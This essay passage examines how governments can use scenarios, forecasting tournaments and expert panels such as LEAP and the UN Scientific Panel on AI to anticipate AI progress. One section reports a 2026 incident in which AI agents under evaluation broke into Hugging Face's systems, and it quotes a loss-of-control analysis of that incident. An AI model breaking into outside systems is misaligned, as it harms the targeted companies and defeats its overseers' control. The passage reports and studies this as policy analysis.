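Given these difficulties, a government could reasonably stop asking for long-range probabilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used four scenarios instead in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate through 2030. The Northlines, a newspaper, reported that the scenarios range from a plateau at about the level of early 2026 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities, and that experts had little confidence in their own predictions.

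The UK government has done something similar. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, which also vary in how widely people use AI, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. An earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, says that scenarios "are not predictions" and describes them as a tool for finding a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a false probability can do more harm than none. If a ministry had treated each item on Kahn and Wiener's list as 90% likely, it would have planned for dozens of developments that never happened. There is no base rate for AI systems that surpass people at most tasks. An official who hears that "progress continues" has a 60% chance may plan only for that and neglect the other scenarios, whereas she would have to consider each of four scenarios presented as equals.

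Scenarios also handle combinations of uncertainties better. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 possible futures, and no panel could give sensible probabilities for all of them. A few well-chosen scenarios can show how rapid progress and poor international cooperation might make each other worse. If one policy works in every scenario, the government doesn't need to know which scenario is likely. For example, training some officials to test AI systems costs little and would be useful on any of the OECD's four paths.

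### What a budget holder can do with four plausible futures

Most large spending decisions aren't like that. Suppose the science ministry can automate ten laboratories, automate two, or wait. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each option, in millions of euros, under the four OECD headings.

| Option | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate ten | −60 | −20 | 40 | 100 |
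| Automate two | −10 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No option is best in all four futures. If the budget holder thinks the futures are equally likely, she should automate ten laboratories, for an average gain of 15 million. If she assigns them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in the order of the table, automating ten would lose 12 million on average, and she should automate two instead. The best choice depends on how likely each future is, so telling her only that all four are plausible does not help her choose.

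She would still be relying on probabilities if she picked the option with the least bad worst case, which is to wait. Her choice would then depend on the worst scenario on the list, however unlikely it is. If the scenario writers had left out "stalls", the same rule would have led her to automate two. In deciding which futures were likely enough to include, the writers made a crude probability judgement that gives full weight to every future above their threshold and none to those below it.

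She doesn't need precise probabilities, though. Suppose stalling is as likely as slowing, and continuing is as likely as accelerating. Automating ten laboratories is then the best option if the chance that progress continues or accelerates is above about 45%. She would make the same decision whether a panel put that chance at 60% or 80%, so even a rough long-range forecast can be worth paying for. If the panel said 45%, she would learn that the decision was close, and might look for a contract that let her start with two laboratories and add more later.

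Probabilities are also easier to revise than a list of "plausible" scenarios, where each scenario can only be kept or removed. AI systems have improved a good deal since the OECD published its paper in February 2026, so a plateau at that month's level is no longer possible, though progress could still stall at a higher one. Someone who had given stalling a 20% chance could have lowered the figure as the year went on.

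The two approaches can be combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on both the OECD's scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts. However, its summary calls it plausible that progress will slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, without giving the probability of each. A budget holder who read only the summary would have to estimate those probabilities herself, and she is unlikely to do this better than the experts who declined to.

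## How experts and superforecasters did on AI progress

AI is a useful test of whom a government should ask for forecasts, because experts and superforecasters have answered the same questions about it and some of the outcomes are now known. Both groups underestimated progress. In 2022 the superforecasters were further off than the experts, but by 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions.

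### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters and 89 were experts.

Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after a second debate everyone gave individual forecasts again. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Unlike members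 of a typical committee, they did not have to sign an agreed text.

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about what AI systems would achieve. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

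| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each figure as a yes-or-no forecast gives the experts an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

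All four results happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence for the experts' forecasts than to four. Four independent results would favour those forecasts by about 65 to 1, but a single one would favour them by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

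The experts lost some of their advantage over the superforecasters on questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have been more optimistic about technology rather than better informed about AI.

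Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. The institute notes that these baselines did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

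### Accuracy and views about long-run risk

The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-run risks to believe. It did not, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that after four months of debate neither group had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. If so, a ministry would gain little by funding longer debates between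 the two groups.

Some harder questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Who sits on LEAP

For years the main evidence about experts' views on AI came from large surveys of researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Researchers may have had good reason to change their minds after ChatGPT, but planners can't do much with a date that moves 13 years between surveys a year apart.

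*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses of such surveys. Most sampled only AI and computer science researchers, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. Many questions lacked clear resolution criteria, and the surveys did not pay respondents for accuracy.

LEAP began in June 2025 as an attempt to do better. It recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would likely consult. It sought highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. It also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. LEAP therefore selects experts partly for eminence but collects their forecasts privately.

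The members answer a survey with written resolution criteria every month, and their pay depends partly on their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each early survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists completed at least one survey, and among company staff only 57 of 1,640 did. The rest of the panel presumably came through recommendations. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had hoped to recruit, and their main conclusions did not change. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers can observe. If engineers who had seen unreleased models were too busy or not free to answer, reweighting would not make up for their missing knowledge.

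### LEAP's forecasts and the results

Unlike the disputed question about scenarios for 2030, several of LEAP's forecasts can already be compared with results.

| Question | Experts' median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
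| Longest tasks done with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on difficult programming problems. The experts gave their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score they had expected for 2030 on the benchmark's Hard set, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure by how much.

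In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%. He writes about AI and sits on the panel. He does not say which tier he means, though 53% would be eight problems out of 15.

FrontierMath problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. LEAP's question covered only Tiers 1 to 3, so scores on Tier 4, a harder set, don't count towards it. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He again names no tier, but he compares these scores with his own answer to LEAP's question.

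An AI system's task time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it mostly on software tasks. LEAP asked about the horizon at 80% success. The better-known figures are for 50% success and are much longer for the same system, so comparing LEAP's forecasts with them would make the forecasts look worse than they were.

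The experts made this forecast between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the figure given to them was 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median for the end of the year was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

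The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, so after 2026 each doubling would have to take nearly three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. A client who noticed this could have asked the experts why they expected progress to slow so sharply.

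The seven Millennium Prize problems are famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median forecast for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

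In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

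The 60% forecast for 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but the 20% forecast for 2030 gets 0.64. Both forecasts came from the same people and concerned the same event, which happened about a year after they answered. At a steady rate, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 is about 4% a year. Other forecasters did no better. Todd had given 7% by December 2027, and he reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

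The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. LEAP asked both groups in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much AI would matter by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which left the two groups close together. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. A ministry therefore can't assume that superforecasters will always be the more cautious group.

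### Forecasts that went better

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The newsletter AI Digest recruited them mainly through its own readers and followers. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

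| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
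| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, where the forecasters' uncertainty was also fairly well calibrated. They could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

Many of them had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for that benchmark was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. It also helped that the questions looked only about a year ahead. Members who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later, so the group's belief in rapid progress probably doesn't explain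 its accuracy.

They were less accurate about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

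An older tournament had mixed results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the crowd was neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, because its errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, but the crowd scored well below its average on other Metaculus questions, even though there was prize money.

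Prieto doubts that some of these questions were really about AI progress. One set concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

### The pilot on accelerating AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI might soon speed up AI research. The two organizations measured progress by "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of the methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year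 period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The organisers then asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable, and a government could watch for evidence of whether it was doing so.

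The two groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

These figures are fragile because the groups were small and some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also unusual, since all had experience forecasting AI but only one had a doctorate in computer science.

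### Why the forecasts ran low

One likely reason is that forecasters neglected trends that compound. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected spending on training AI to grow by 6 to 11% a year, and the experts by 6 to 20%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch's estimate was 34 to 91%. Over five years, the superforecasters' rates would multiply spending by less than 2, while Epoch's would multiply it by 4 to 26. Forecasters who expected so little growth in spending would naturally expect less capable models too.

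Benchmark scores are also easy to extrapolate badly. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The first raises the log-odds, the scale used for combining forecasts, by 0.7 and the second by 0.8. The best FrontierMath score went from 2% in November 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. Extending a straight line through those scores gives 67% for September 2026, while doing the same with their log-odds gives 89%, much closer to the 94% that Todd reports.

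That calculation was made in hindsight, and similar reasoning can fail. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench scores to rise quickly because the scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and their forecasts were too high. But one trend line published in advance did well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI had probably done so.

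Base rates from slower-moving technologies may also have misled people. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, where the best first guess is often that little will change. The same caution worked well for them on hydrogen and carbon capture, and it would have improved RAND's 1964 forecasts. A forecaster in 2022 could not have known for sure that AI would be an exception.

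Knowing more about AI did not reliably keep people from underestimating its progress. In a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, professional forecasters greatly underestimated future AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated scores again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more than these forecasters did, whereas in the 2022 tournament experts underestimated it less.

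The choice of questions may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. Organisers tend to pick tests that AI does badly on, since nobody needs a forecast for a test it has already passed, and AI companies then work hard to improve on the same tests. Most cautious forecasters will look too conservative when judged on such tests. This can't explain why forecasters underestimated revenue or failed to predict the solution of two Millennium Prize problems.

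Some questions also gave forecasters starting figures that were too low. LEAP told its members that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. AI Digest gave a revenue figure that included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, which missed about four months of rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that a correct starting figure would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

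A precise question can also exclude an event that the client cares about. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A minister might well have counted this as such a restriction, but it did not qualify because Anthropic had already released the models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains.

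### Adoption and economic effects

People often say that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much it will change the world. The Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators, which loosely fits this claim, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI Digest's readers also expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

But adoption has mostly been faster than forecast. Todd reports that most people on LEAP expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025; the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

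Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They may have been right partly by luck. If they expected small effects only because they expected weak AI systems, they underestimated the systems and overestimated how much strong systems would have changed the economy by now, and the two errors cancelled out. A finance ministry that raised its growth forecast in proportion to every surprising benchmark score would correct the first error but keep the second, so its forecast would be too high.

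### The missing committee

No eminent committee answered any of these questions with dates and probabilities, so we don't know whether one would have done better or worse. LEAP includes many people whom a government might appoint to a committee, but they answered separately. Their errors show that distinguished people can underestimate AI progress, but LEAP didn't test what a year of meetings, secret briefings and cross-examined witnesses would have added.

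The heads of AI companies are eminent and probably better informed than anyone on these panels. Todd judges that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. But nobody decided in advance which of their remarks would count as forecasts. They also have money at stake and can help make their predictions come true, as the air force did with von Kármán's.

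Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A government could easily have appointed both men to the same committee, which would then have had to agree on wording that both accepted.

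## The panels that now advise governments on AI

Two large groups of experts now advise governments on AI. One is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. The other wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes forecasts from a structured elicitation.

### How the UN chose forty experts

The UN General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. It had promised to do so a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. According to the panel's *FAQ*, an open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected two co-chairs, the computer scientist and Turing Award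 winner Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

The UN's main criterion for panel members was outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. It also wanted a mix of disciplines, regions, and rich and poor countries, and it gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality. The published criteria don't include a record of accurate forecasting.

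The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. China and the United States together have a tenth of the seats, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. But nationality understates the industry's presence. The nominees that AFP reported in *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) included a French director at Google DeepMind and an Ethiopian scientist at Microsoft. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

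Regional balance could improve the panel's forecasts as well as serve a political purpose. Forty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent judges. If different training and experience lowered the correlation to 0.2, they would provide as much as four or five. But this only works if someone collects the members' judgements separately, whereas the panel writes a joint text.

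### What the members agreed to

The resolution does not specify how the panel should reach agreement. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead, which left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules of procedure. They had little time, because the panel first met in March and had to report before a UN conference in Geneva on 6 July. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

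The disclaimer in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel does not say what counts as consensus or what happens to minority views. Readers cannot tell a sentence that 39 members support from one that 25 support. This is a serious omission because the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements.

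The wording is vague, as negotiated texts usually are. For example, the panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Tucker and colleagues want the panel to use calibrated language, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, so a large official panel can give numerical probabilities.

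### The July report as a forecast

The panel covers the future of AI in only a few lines. In the short term it expects larger models, wide use of "reasoning models" and early AI agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term it expects systems that can reason about causes, networks of agents, and robots that work with AI. In the long term it expects agents that organise and improve themselves, and exponential acceleration of the technology. The panel doesn't define these terms in years or give a probability for any item, so no one can score its forecasts.

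It is even hard to tell whether some of these things had already happened. The table compares three items with descriptions of the present from elsewhere in the same report.

| Expected development | Term | What the panel describes as happening now |
|---|---|---|
| Early agents handling real tasks | Short | AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code |
| Coordinated networks of agents | Medium | Agents "increasingly orchestrate other AI agents" |
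| Exponential acceleration | Long | The length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every 4.6 months, down from 6.6 |

The panel probably meant something stronger in each case, but an assessor in 2035 could mark all three as correct using evidence the panel already had when it wrote them.

The passage also fits poorly with the rest of its section. In it, the panel writes that a "double shortage" of energy and good data is holding back steady progress, but two pages earlier it finds that improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating. The shortage claim seems to come from the only source the passage cites, a 2025 foresight study by the AI Alliance Network based on 21 group sessions and 32 interviews with AI researchers. That study asked what AI would look like in ten years, and the panel should at least have stated that time frame.

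The panel also had the material for a dated forecast. It writes that if current trends continue, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and it gives a doubling time of four to seven months for task length. METR's figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours at 80% success. Extending that trend gives eight-hour tasks between October 2026 and February 2027, and 40-hour tasks between about August 2027 and July 2028. Readers could check those dates and see that "soon" covers nearly two years.

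The panel's FAQ calls it an "early-warning system", and a warning is a forecast, so it is hard to argue that the panel's job is only to synthesise existing research. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. Probabilities are the obvious tool for governments in that position. The panel could not easily run a forecasting tournament in three months, but its mandate does not stop it from reporting the results of tournaments run by others.

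### A number borrowed from economists

The panel did this once, in its section on the economy. It first gives published estimates that range from a rise in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold and wages collapse. It then cites a 2026 structured elicitation in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for the United States was 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly.

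This is much more useful than the list of trajectories because it has a quantity, a country and a date, and shows how the answer depends on AI's progress. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement was within scenarios, not between them. So even if a finance ministry learned exactly how fast AI would improve, its economists would still disagree about the effect on productivity. The ministry can use that finding to decide which research to fund, and a committee that negotiates a single text could not have produced it.

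The panel describes the 1.2% figure in two ways. The main text calls it AI's contribution to productivity. A footnote, which most ministers won't read, calls it productivity growth and doesn't mention AI's share. American total factor productivity has grown by very roughly 1% a year in recent decades, so the median economist expected an almost ordinary five years if the footnote is right, but expected AI alone to more than double the usual rate if the main text is right. The footnote is probably right, since a contribution of 1.2% a year would come to about 13% over a decade, far above the low estimates that the panel quotes just before it.

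### The first thematic brief

Between annual reports, the panel can publish short briefs on subjects of its choice. Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny. In July the panel listed possible subjects such as child safety, the environment and financial markets, but its first brief assessed an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, in an "advance unedited version", so that world leaders would have it at that week's meetings in New York.

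In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three have now come together outside a laboratory. The panel concludes that stopping this incident doesn't mean humans can reliably keep control of agents, especially more capable ones.

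Committees do this kind of work well. A forecasting crowd could have estimated the chance of another break-in, but it would not have explained how the first one happened or which safeguards had failed. Publishing within weeks also counters the complaint that eminent committees are slow.

The brief does not give a forecast, however. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it warns readers not to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Both statements are sensible, but a minister deciding how much to spend on safeguards learns only that a severe loss of control is possible but not certain. The panel could have given a probability range for a narrower event, such as another agent breaking into an outside company's systems within a year.

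### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mixes the methods more deliberately. About a hundred experts contributed, and governments and international bodies nominated its advisory panel, which gives the report some of the standing of a UN committee. It also draws on forecasts about the future of AI from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

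Its chair, Bengio, had more control than a committee chair usually does. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) says he had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. The British government, which commissioned the report, planned to pay Mila, the research institute he founded, £720,000 to employ staff who answered to him. Giving one person this much control avoids some of the faults of negotiation, because writers with one editor don't need wording that a hundred people can accept. But it also makes the report depend more on that person's judgement.

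In principle, this mixture has the strengths of both methods. The forecasters supply numbers that can be checked later, and the experts explain them to ministers who would not consult a forecasting website. A committee that had to defend a figure might also examine it more closely than the forecasters did.

In practice the two parts are only loosely connected. The advisory panel's members put their names to the text as a whole, but none has given or endorsed a probability. The writers choose which forecasts to include and can omit any that weaken their argument. The numbers can also be left out before they reach the reader, as they were in the report's summary. Printed forecasts can soon be out of date, because the forecasters may change their minds the following month.

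Borrowing forecasts does not make them more accurate. The same expert panel set several of its estimates of AI progress too low, and a low estimate in an official report will mislead more people than one on a website. A committee report that uses elicited forecasts combines the committee's authority with the elicitation's clarity, but it matches the elicitation's accuracy only if the writers report the numbers correctly and keep them up to date. The UN panel's trouble with the 1.2% figure shows that this can't be assumed.

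### Are authority and accuracy different goods?

Defenders of official panels could accept all this and reply that governments need fairness from them more than accuracy, because if 193 countries are to negotiate about AI, they need a text that most of them regard as fair. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that it would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* similarly argues that shared scientific foundations make lasting action possible, and gives aviation as an example.

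Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, distinguishes political legitimacy from scientific credibility. Governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs. Credibility comes from rigorous methods and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Too much government involvement destroys credibility, and too little makes the findings irrelevant.

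The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, give governments and scientists defined roles. Governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary line by line. This is slow and increasingly difficult, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later.

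The UN's AI panel has given up that advantage. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a bigger role in nominations, but rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, so no government reviews or approves its findings. This protects the panel's independence and makes annual reports possible. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow about a thousandfold in six years. But the lack of government review also means that no government has agreed to the text, even though member states appointed its authors.

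In some fields, governments act on forecasts that no eminent person has endorsed. A minister will evacuate a town when the weather service gives a storm a 70% chance of hitting it, because the service has a long public record. AI forecasters have a short record that includes some large misses, so for now they probably do need endorsement from someone with more authority. There is little evidence that governments have acted on tournament forecasts without it.

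Oweke is right that legitimacy matters, but he doesn't describe a decision that governments took because of the IPCC or IPBES, so we can't tell from his article how much it matters. Authority also increases a forecast's effect whether the forecast is right or wrong, as ALPAC's report on machine translation showed. Suppose an accurate forecast would improve a decision by €10 million but has a 5% chance of influencing it, while a panel's vaguer advice would improve it by €2 million and has a 50% chance. The panel's advice is then worth twice as much on average, €1 million against €500,000. But if the panel is wrong and following its advice would cost €2 million, the same 50% chance of influence produces an expected loss of €1 million.

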